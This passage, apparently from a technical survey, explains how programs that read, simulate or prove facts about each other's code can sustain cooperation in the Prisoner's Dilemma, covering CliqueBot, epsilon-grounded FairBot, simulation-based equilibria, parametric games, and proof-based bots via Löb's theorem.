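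The second pair eventually stop getting useful evidence because a long record of shared defection has two good explanations. The players could be copies, or they could be two separate players who both always defect. Once the learners have ruled out every independent policy that would have cooperated by now, further rounds hardly help them tell these apart. A learner could test this by cooperating once. If the other player also cooperated, they could not be two players who always defect, and her credence that she faces a copy would jump. But cooperating has a lower expected payoff in that round, and she gives no weight to later rounds. Her copy reasons identically, so neither tries it. A learner who cared about future rounds might, though the paper leaves agents that explore in this way for later work.

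These learners show that identical players who reason evidentially need not end up cooperating. An outsider who knew their code could be certain that their moves would always match, but the learners act on their own credence in the link, which is too low for them to cooperate. Nothing they observe reveals a mistake, because in the long run they correctly expect mutual defection in every round. Their play therefore approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium just as closely as that of the pair who cooperate.

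The credence learners need before they cooperate depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner who expects an unrelated partner to defect will cooperate once her credence that her partner is a copy exceeds 1/3, as Alice would. The bound on α falls to m∞/(2 + m∞), or 0.2 in the invented example. Learners who start at 0.3 would then cooperate eventually, but those who start at 0.15 would still defect forever, because their credence never rises above about 0.26.

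Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue that α should be large. Their argument makes a negligible α hard to defend, but it doesn't show that α must exceed the threshold. A learner should give more prior weight to simpler hypotheses, and a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good reason to favor a pair of copies over any particular pair of different agents, but α has to be weighed against all such pairs together, and there are vastly more of them than pairs of copies.

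The same pattern can arise without evidential reasoning. In another version of the example, the learners treat the other player as part of an external environment and assign a prior probability of α to the hypothesis that this environment copies whatever they do. If α is above m∞/(1 + m∞), these learners also come to cooperate, but they do so because they believe that their cooperation causes the other player's. That belief is false, since the other player chooses separately in the same round, but it fits every outcome they see because the other player always makes the same move.

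## Programs that match or simulate each other's code

Some of the learners that Meulemans and colleagues describe cooperate because they wrongly believe their own cooperation causes the other player's. In a program game, that belief can be true. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. A player's code can then affect her opponent's move, so even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to cooperate with a stranger.

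### The program game

A program game starts from an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that takes the opponent's code as its input and returns a move. The moves then earn the usual payoffs. If run(p, q) is the move that program p makes after reading program q, player 1's payoff from submitting p against q is

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)).

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would get more by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where he was thinking of software agents that act for people on the internet. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, and each would most like only the other to do so. He built on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs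 can read. The idea is older than the term. Oesterheld, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), credits Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 with first showing that the idea allows cooperation, and Ariel Rubinstein with showing it again in 1998.

Every program must eventually make a move, whatever code it reads. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a programming language without loops. In richer languages, two programs that examine each other might never stop.

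A causal reasoner defects against her twin because she holds the twin's move fixed. In a program game, she holds only the opponent's program fixed, because her choice does not affect it. His move may still depend on hers, since his program reads her code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that a player's choice can in this sense affect what the opponent does.

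Suppose there are only three programs to choose from. DefectBot always defects, CooperateBot always cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Player 1 chooses the row:

| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

CliqueBot does better than DefectBot against CliqueBot and equally well against the other two. If there is any chance r that the opponent has submitted CliqueBot, a causal reasoner expects 2r more from CliqueBot than from DefectBot. She doesn't need to believe that the players think alike or treat her choice as evidence of his. (With more programs available, DefectBot could be the better choice, for example against a strange opponent that cooperates only with DefectBot.)

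The argument depends on each program's move being final. If a player could see the result and then replace her program's move with her own, a causal reasoner would let CliqueBot secure the opponent's cooperation and then defect herself. CliqueBot doesn't reconsider its move in this way, because it follows its instructions without calculating payoffs. The player does all the reasoning about payoffs beforehand, when she decides which program to submit.

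### Cooperating with an exact match

CliqueBot needs only two instructions:

1. If the opponent's code is identical to this program's code, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets R, which is 3. If one player submits anything else, the codes differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets S or P, depending on what her own program does. She gets at most P, which is 1, so she loses at least 2 by switching. This holds for every program she might submit, including one that randomises, because CliqueBot defects whenever the codes differ, regardless of what the other program does.

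DefectBot played against itself is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes carries over to the program game, since the players can submit programs that make the same moves and ignore the code they read. In the table, either player could replace DefectBot with CliqueBot without lowering its payoff, but would gain only if the other did the same.

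Tennenholtz also proved a general result about which payoffs the players can get. It is called a folk theorem because it resembles a long-known result about repeated games. For two players, it says that a pair of expected payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Feasible.** Some pair of strategies produces these payoffs, where each player may randomise independently.
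- **Individually rational.** Each player gets at least her "threat point", the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is 1, because she can always defect, and if the other defects too she can do no better.

The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma goes as follows.

1. DefectBot gets at least 1 against every program. No equilibrium can therefore give a player less than 1, since she would switch to DefectBot.
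2. Now take any feasible pair of payoffs of at least 1 each, and the chances of cooperating that produce it. Write both chances into a single program.
3. When the opponent's code is identical, this program looks up which player it is acting for and cooperates with that player's chance. When the code differs, it defects.
4. If both players submit the program, they get the chosen payoffs. If one submits something else, she meets certain defection and gets at most 1, so she doesn't gain.

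In other games, the program responds to a mismatch by playing whatever strategy holds the other player to her threat point. The two copies can act differently because each has access to its player's number, as in the game with numbered copies that Dai used to argue against his own theory.

The theorem therefore allows very unequal outcomes. In Daniel Filan's 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player's expected payoff is 1.8 and the second's is 3.8. The first player can't do better by cooperating less, because any change to her program would make the other defect every time. The second player's rate of cooperation could fall as low as a third, which would leave the first with exactly 1. Mutual cooperation is one of very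 many equilibria. Dependency equilibria have the same lower limit on payoffs and leave the same problem of choosing between equilibria.

### How a comment destroys cooperation

Suppose two players agree to submit CliqueBot, but one adds a comment to her copy. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. The two texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

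The comment doesn't change the program's rule. Both versions defect against any third program, and the only difference is that each accepts its own text and rejects the other's. A player who took the logical view might well regard the two programs as running the same computation, and the players may have had exactly the same intentions, yet the programs are certain to defect against each other. Oesterheld points out to Filan that an extra space has the same effect. So does rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

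Players who can talk beforehand might agree on the exact text of their programs, but players who write them separately are very unlikely to produce the same text by chance. A program could ignore comments and spaces when comparing, but other harmless differences could still make the comparison fail, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike.

A looser test can also lead a program to cooperate with opponents that defect. Oesterheld recalls an online tournament from around 2014 in which many entries looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. This trick doesn't work against CliqueBot because a program with exactly the same code must behave the same way.

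### Copying a simulated opponent

A program can run the opponent's program to see what it does, rather than compare their texts. The simplest version runs the opponent's program with its own code as input, then makes the same move. If one player had to publish such a program first, the other would do best to submit a program that cooperates. But when both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither makes a move.

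Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents this with a small random chance of stopping. His ε-grounded FairBot works like this:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and make the same move.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 9 if ε is 0.1. The last run in the chain cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it simulated, so both programs always cooperate, however small ε is.

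Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation, and the real game is played once.

To find out whether two such programs are in equilibrium, suppose player 2 has submitted one and player 1 considers something else. Whatever she writes will cooperate with some probability q after reading player 2's code. It gets the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't arrange to cooperate only when player 2's program is running it. (If it randomises, its real move and its simulated move are separate draws.)

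Player 2's program cooperates without simulating with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated move of player 1, who cooperates with probability q. It therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q². A cooperating partner in the similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues responds in the same way. Their b, the chance that the partner follows a change of plan, corresponds to 1 − ε. Full cooperation requires b to be at least 2/3, so ε can be at most 1/3. Their players must already have a value for b when the game begins, whereas player 1 can read 1 − ε from her opponent's code.

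DefectBot would gain only if ε exceeded 1/2, but a program that defects some of the time can gain sooner:

| ε | Average length of the chain | Expected payoff for always defecting | Highest payoff player 1 can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 99 | 1.04 | 3, by always cooperating |
| **0.1** | 9 | 1.40 | 3, by always cooperating |
| **1/3** | 2 | 2.33 | 3, by always cooperating |
| **0.4** | 1.5 | 2.60 | 3.02, by cooperating 83% of the time |
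| **0.5** | 1 | 3.00 | 3.125, by cooperating 50% of the time |

The limit depends on the payoffs. For a game with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, Oesterheld gives 2/3.

The program responds only to what its opponent does, so comments and spacing in the opponent's code don't affect it. Two versions with different values of ε also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves that the program also cooperates with proof-based FairBot, even though FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates instead of simulating it. CliqueBot defects against both programs.

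The ε-grounded FairBot is robust, but DefectBot can exploit it. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its expected payoff is 1 − ε, while DefectBot's is 1 + 4ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the simulations. Filan thinks the long exchanges between two such programs are wasteful because they always end the same way. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result.

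The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 3 when it could have had 5. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake. He imagines a player who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third checks how its opponent treats the second, and so on. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot will do badly against the second program. However, he expects few people to submit such a list in a real tournament, where an entry that always cooperates is more likely to be a blunder. His defence therefore depends on how much reason the player has to think that her opponent used such a list.

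### What simulation cannot sustain

The ε-grounded FairBot may never finish running when there are more than two players, because it has to predict what each of the others will do. If every run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, new simulations can start faster than old ones end. The recurrence in an appendix to the 2024 version of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* implies that when ε is 0.1, the process has only a one-in-nine chance of ever finishing.

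Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by making the simulations stop together. Each program gets a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below ε. If that number is at the front of the list, the program moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, giving them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs therefore start closer to the stopping point, and programs with the same list stop at the same number. Each program can treat the results as the history of a repeated game and respond to several earlier rounds, not just the last.

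What simulation can achieve depends on where the random numbers come from. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as general as Tennenholtz's for the case where all the real programs receive the same list of random numbers. Simulation can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than her threat point, and the players can correlate their moves. The programs may have to punish any player who uses a private source of randomness, because the others could not predict her real program's move by simulating it.

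The general theorem fails if each program has only a private list of random numbers. A program can run its opponent's code with its own random numbers, but the real opponent will use different ones. A player who defects with probability q can arrange for each opponent to detect a defection with probability at most q, independently of whether she really defects.

A game of trust between two players shows why this matters. The first has $3, which she can keep or send to the second. If she sends it, it becomes $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose her program runs his program once and sends the money only if that run returns the $4. If his program is greedy with probability q, he expects

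(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

which is more than the $2 he gets by always being fair, as long as q is below 1/2. He does best to be greedy a quarter of the time. But if her program runs his twice, with separate random numbers, and requires both runs to be fair, he expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which never exceeds 2. The second check removes the gain from occasional greed. It causes no endless loop here, because a program that is always fair doesn't need to simulate anyone.

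Extra checks cannot secure every outcome. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects normally gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, but if all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get 14. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does.

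The two remaining pirates could deter a defector by hiring lawyers, but only if both do, and with private randomness they can't be sure of that. Suppose pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the others independently hires a lawyer with that same probability. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 expects 10.75, more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. If they punish him by defecting instead, he still expects about 10.66.

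That calculation applies to the programs Cooper and colleagues designed, but they prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that use the others' code only by running it cannot keep all three pirates cooperating. They show that every such program is in effect on some random time step and can detect only defections that begin on earlier steps. Suppose pirate 1 defects from the last step he reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter him, pirate 2 must reach a later step with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then start defecting at that later step, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach an even later step with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of pirate 1's last such step.

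Programs that match code can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. All three pirates submit the same text, and if one text differs, the other two programs both hire lawyers, leaving the deviator with 9. These two always punish together because they read the same text. Programs that simulate each other using private random numbers can get different results, so they cannot sustain full cooperation here, although they are less brittle than programs that match code.

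The ε-grounded FairBot shows that mutual cooperation is possible in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma even when randomness is private. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for private randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The theorem covers payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting always gains 1, but not 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in general is still an open question.

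### Programs made of adjustable numbers

Many modern programs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters instead of a few readable instructions. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model this case by having each player choose parameters instead of code. In their simplest version each player i chooses one number, θᵢ, between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

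σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ fixes how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither responds at all.

The players learn by gradient ascent, which means that each repeatedly nudges her own number in whichever direction raises her own expected payoff. Suppose both start at 0, so that each cooperates half the time. If one player raises her number slightly, her own chance of cooperating rises by some small amount δ and the other's by γδ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the change in her own behaviour costs her 1.5δ and the change in his gains her 3.5γδ. She therefore moves towards cooperation when γ exceeds 3/7. In general the threshold is

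γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

When a match is equally likely after either move, an evidential reasoner needs the other player's chance of cooperating to be higher by the same 3/7 if she cooperates than if she defects. The threshold in this model falls to 1/4 as the players approach mutual defection and rises to 2/3 as they approach mutual cooperation, the same limits as for b in a similarity equilibrium.

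These thresholds determine which direction of small change raises a player's payoff, but a large change in the other direction can still raise it. With a coupling of 1.5, the learners moved to the corner where both numbers are 5 and both players almost always cooperate. Todorov and colleagues checked every other number that one player could choose there and found none that gave her a higher payoff. With a coupling of 0.7, which is above even the 2/3 threshold, the same corner was not an equilibrium. A player who lowers her number from 5 to −4.5 cooperates only 27% of the time, while her partner still cooperates 86% of the time, so her expected payoff rises from 3 to about 3.96.

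Small differences in parameters cause only small differences in behaviour in this model, so cooperation can't collapse over an added comment, as it does with CliqueBot. However, the link between the players is built into the formula rather than written by the players. Todorov and colleagues relaxed this in a further experiment, in which small neural networks also learned how strongly to respond to each player's number. Pairs that started with the equivalent of a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs. Pairs that started with no response to either number did not reliably do so, although the same networks were capable of cooperating.

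## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

Two programs that simulate each other need some way to stop, such as a small random chance of choosing a move without simulating the opponent. A program can avoid this problem by proving something about its opponent's code instead of running it. Programmers already prove facts about software, for example that a loop always ends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. A theorem in logic implies that two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first.

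### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also prove facts about programs, because we can write a program's code as a number and describe the steps of running it as arithmetic. If a program stops and cooperates, PA proves that it does.

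Proofs can be written as numbers too. For any statement A, there is therefore a statement of arithmetic which means that some number encodes a PA proof of A. Logicians write it as □A, and one can read it as "A is provable". Since □A is itself a statement of arithmetic, it can appear inside PA's own proofs. If "A → B" means "if A, then B", three facts about the box are enough for what follows:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
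- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. It says that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The statement □A → A means that if PA proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only when it already proves A. For example, let A be "0 = 1". PA can refute A, so if it proved □A → A, it would also prove that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

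The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Suppose PA proves □A → A.

1. Construct a statement L that is equivalent, in PA, to □L → A. In words, L means "if this statement is provable, then A".
2. PA proves L → (□L → A). By the first two facts about the box, it also proves □L → (□□L → □A).
3. By the third fact, □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □A.
4. By assumption, □A → A, so PA proves □L → A.
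5. That is what L means, so PA proves L.
6. By the first fact, PA proves □L, and with step 4 it proves A.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published the proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

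1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does, so □A → B. Similarly, □B → A. PA proves both from the programs' code.
2. Together, these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

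*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length meets its copy. Around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on forever. The actual proof avoids this regress because the statement L refers to itself, and it can do so in a finite number of symbols.

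No step requires the two programs to have the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that search for proofs from different axioms. CliqueBot would defect in all these cases.

FairBot is also unexploitable, and the proof is shorter:

1. Suppose FairBot cooperates with some opponent.
2. It does so only after finding a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with it.
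3. If PA proves only true statements about what programs do, then the opponent does cooperate.

So no program can get 5 against FairBot. The most it can get is 3, by cooperating, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Critch considers an objection based on causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move affects the other, so a FairBot might seem to do better by printing "defect". He answers that no program ever defects while FairBot cooperates with it.

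### PrudentBot and its stronger test

Like ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. Their example is a person with a cold, whose virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

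Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, which states that PA is consistent. The second test excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. With the row program's payoff first, the four programs do as follows:

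| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against these opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than any of the other three.

The second test needs the stronger system because it concerns what a program does when a search fails. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that it defects, one has to show that no such proof exists:

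1. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent.
3. PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates.
4. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects.

Step 3 is the extra axiom of PA+1, and PA cannot prove it. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

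PA+1 proves that FairBot passes the second test, and PA can verify that this proof exists. That leaves only the first test, which has the same form as FairBot's rule, so the Löb argument shows that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. The same reasoning shows that two PrudentBots cooperate. If the second test used PA alone, PrudentBot could not prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, and the two would defect against each other.

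Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs something like a test of how its opponent treats a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a program decides only by what it can prove about how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. FairBot's cooperation is now as provable as CooperateBot's, so the program cannot tell them apart and must cooperate with both.

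### Other opponents, and why no program is best

Oesterheld uses the same method to prove that FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. Let E be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If PA proves E, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move.
3. So □E → E, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E.

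In its original form, PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot, because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld solves this by relaxing the test. If ε is 0.1, for example, and PrudentBot requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least 0.9, the two programs cooperate. With this change, all three types of program cooperate with one another, and every pairing is an equilibrium if ε is small enough.

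No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

Barasz and colleagues therefore consider a narrower class, which they call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent behaves towards it and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot all qualify, but CliqueBot doesn't, because it responds to the text of the opponent's code. The outcome of any match between modal agents can be computed by a fixed procedure, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does so. Even within this class, they found three obstacles to naming a best agent:

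- **Arbitrary opponents.** If two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot.
- **Hidden weaknesses.** JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it behaves exactly like FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit it, so tests against modal agents alone cannot tell a safe program from an unsafe one.
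- **Slow opponents.** The family WaitFairBot consists of versions of FairBot whose cooperation takes ever stronger assumptions to prove. Barasz and colleagues state, without including the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with all but finitely many of them.

One program might still be best in a weaker sense. The paper suggests that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, since nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot unless someone has deliberately built them. This suggestion depends on an assumption about which programs people will submit.

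### Searches that end

No one could run FairBot as defined so far. It would search forever if no proof existed, and no general procedure can decide whether a statement is provable. Critch's version searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. It is also called DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".

If DupocBot can only search for proofs of up to ten characters, it cannot prove even that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects against everyone, including a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues think that a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample for proving what DefectBot does. Predicting how two DupocBots play against each other requires a new version of Löb's theorem, because the original puts no bound on the length of the proofs.

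Critch proves one. □ₖA means "A has a proof of at most k characters", and p(k) is the statement that two DupocBots with limit k cooperate.

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate. So □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the proof system can prove this for all k at once.
2. By Critch's theorem, there is some number K for which the system proves "p(k) holds for every k above K". The theorem requires the length limit to grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, which it does here, because the limit is k itself.
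3. To apply that general proof to one value of k, the program needs to write out k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is only 333 digits. When k is large, the whole proof therefore fits within the limit.
4. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Critch extends the result to programs that aren't copies of each other. Any two programs will cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each allows long enough proofs to handle opponents with long code. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. If q is 0.9, two copies of this program both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

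Critch's proof shows that K exists but doesn't give its value, and nobody has calculated it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the underlying question as an open problem: given a proof of □A → A with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of A need? With a good answer, programmers would know how large a limit to set.

How long a program takes to find a proof depends on the order in which it searches, as well as on the proof's length. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the length limit rises, but Critch and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't depend on the order. If the first text a program tried were the right proof, it would cooperate within a fraction of a second. They conjecture that with a well-guided search, two DupocBots could finish on an ordinary computer.

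Levine also refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", and at least two steps in Critch's original do need more support than the paper provides. In the proof of the bounded theorem, Critch observes that one length limit eventually exceeds the sum of several others, then assumes that the proof system can prove this. No such system proves every truth about how fast functions grow, so the assumption needs a separate argument. This is presumably the "internal domination" that, in Levine's account, someone must still establish for a specific system before calculating K. In the extension to programs with different code, Critch states a rule for statements that the system proves outright, but then applies it inside a conditional. Both repairs look routine for simple programs such as DupocBot.

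The theorem also assumes that a proof system can verify its own proofs without using too many extra symbols. Critch and colleagues assumed that the number needed is proportional to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a specific system. That bound is enough for the argument, so in that system the cooperation of two DupocBots with a large enough limit no longer depends on an assumption.

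A length limit causes a more serious problem for PrudentBot. Its second test requires a proof that some search fails, which may have to be longer than the search itself. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof would be of something false. No such proof therefore exists, and the program defects. This means that "this program defects against its copy" is true but has no proof within the limit.

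Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that has the same limit k for both tests. Whether it cooperates with its copy depends on how many symbols a proof system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of length up to n. The proof needs at least some fixed positive power of n symbols, but nobody knows whether about n are enough. The two PrudentBots cooperate if a short enough proof exists and defect otherwise, so we can read all the code of two identical programs and still not know which outcome they reach. This version lacks the natural counterpart of PA+1, which would be a larger limit for the second test.

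### A shorter route to cooperation

James Payor found a lemma that gives a simpler proof of cooperation for programs with a slightly different rule. It says that if PA proves □(□A → A) → A, then PA proves A. The proof assumes the first of these and derives the second:

1. If A is true, then it is true whatever else holds, so A → (□A → A).
2. PA proves step 1, so by the first two facts about the box, □A → □(□A → A).
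3. By assumption, □(□A → A) → A. With step 2, this gives □A → A.
4. PA has now proved □A → A, so it also proves □(□A → A).
5. By the assumption again, PA proves A.

This argument needs no self-referring statement like L, and it doesn't use the third fact about the box.

To apply the lemma, let E be the statement that both players cooperate. Each program now cooperates if PA proves □E → E, meaning "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we do". When two such programs play each other, their code guarantees that □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, PA proves E, and both cooperate. The same proof works for a group of any size, with E as the statement that everyone cooperates.

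A program that follows the new rule is as hard to exploit as FairBot, even though it bases its move on what would follow from a proof that might not exist. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □E → E only if it proves E, so the program cooperates only when PA proves that everyone does. Payor's lemma makes the proof of cooperation easier, but the proof that the program is safe still relies on Löb's theorem.

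### When no proof turns up

PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot needs PA+1. One apparent way around this is a program that searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates and a proof that the opponent defects. As soon as it finds either, it copies the move it has proved the opponent will make. Against DefectBot, it finds a proof of defection and defects, and PA can verify this by following the program's steps.

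Against its own copy, however, the program may defect. If it first finds a proof that the copy cooperates, both cooperate, and if it first finds a proof that the copy defects, both defect. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the search. This doesn't make PA inconsistent, because changing the order changes the program, so the two proofs are about different programs. A programmer could favor cooperation by giving the search for a proof of cooperation a long head start.

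An even simpler change has the same effect. CupodBot, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. It never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, since it defects only after proving that the opponent will. Yet Critch and colleagues show that two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other. If "both defect" has a short enough proof, both programs find it and defect. Given this implication, the bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

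| | If it finds a proof | If it finds no proof | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

Both programs are designed to match the opponent's move. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When either program plays a copy of itself, Löb's theorem shows that it will find the proof it needs to depart from its default. Two copies of DupocBot therefore cooperate, and two copies of CupodBot defect.

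Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would exploit CupodBot, but they couldn't prove it. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, which suggests a proof by symmetry, but the proof checker inside each program might not treat the two words symmetrically. For example, if it represents them by different numbers, a statement about cooperation could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection.

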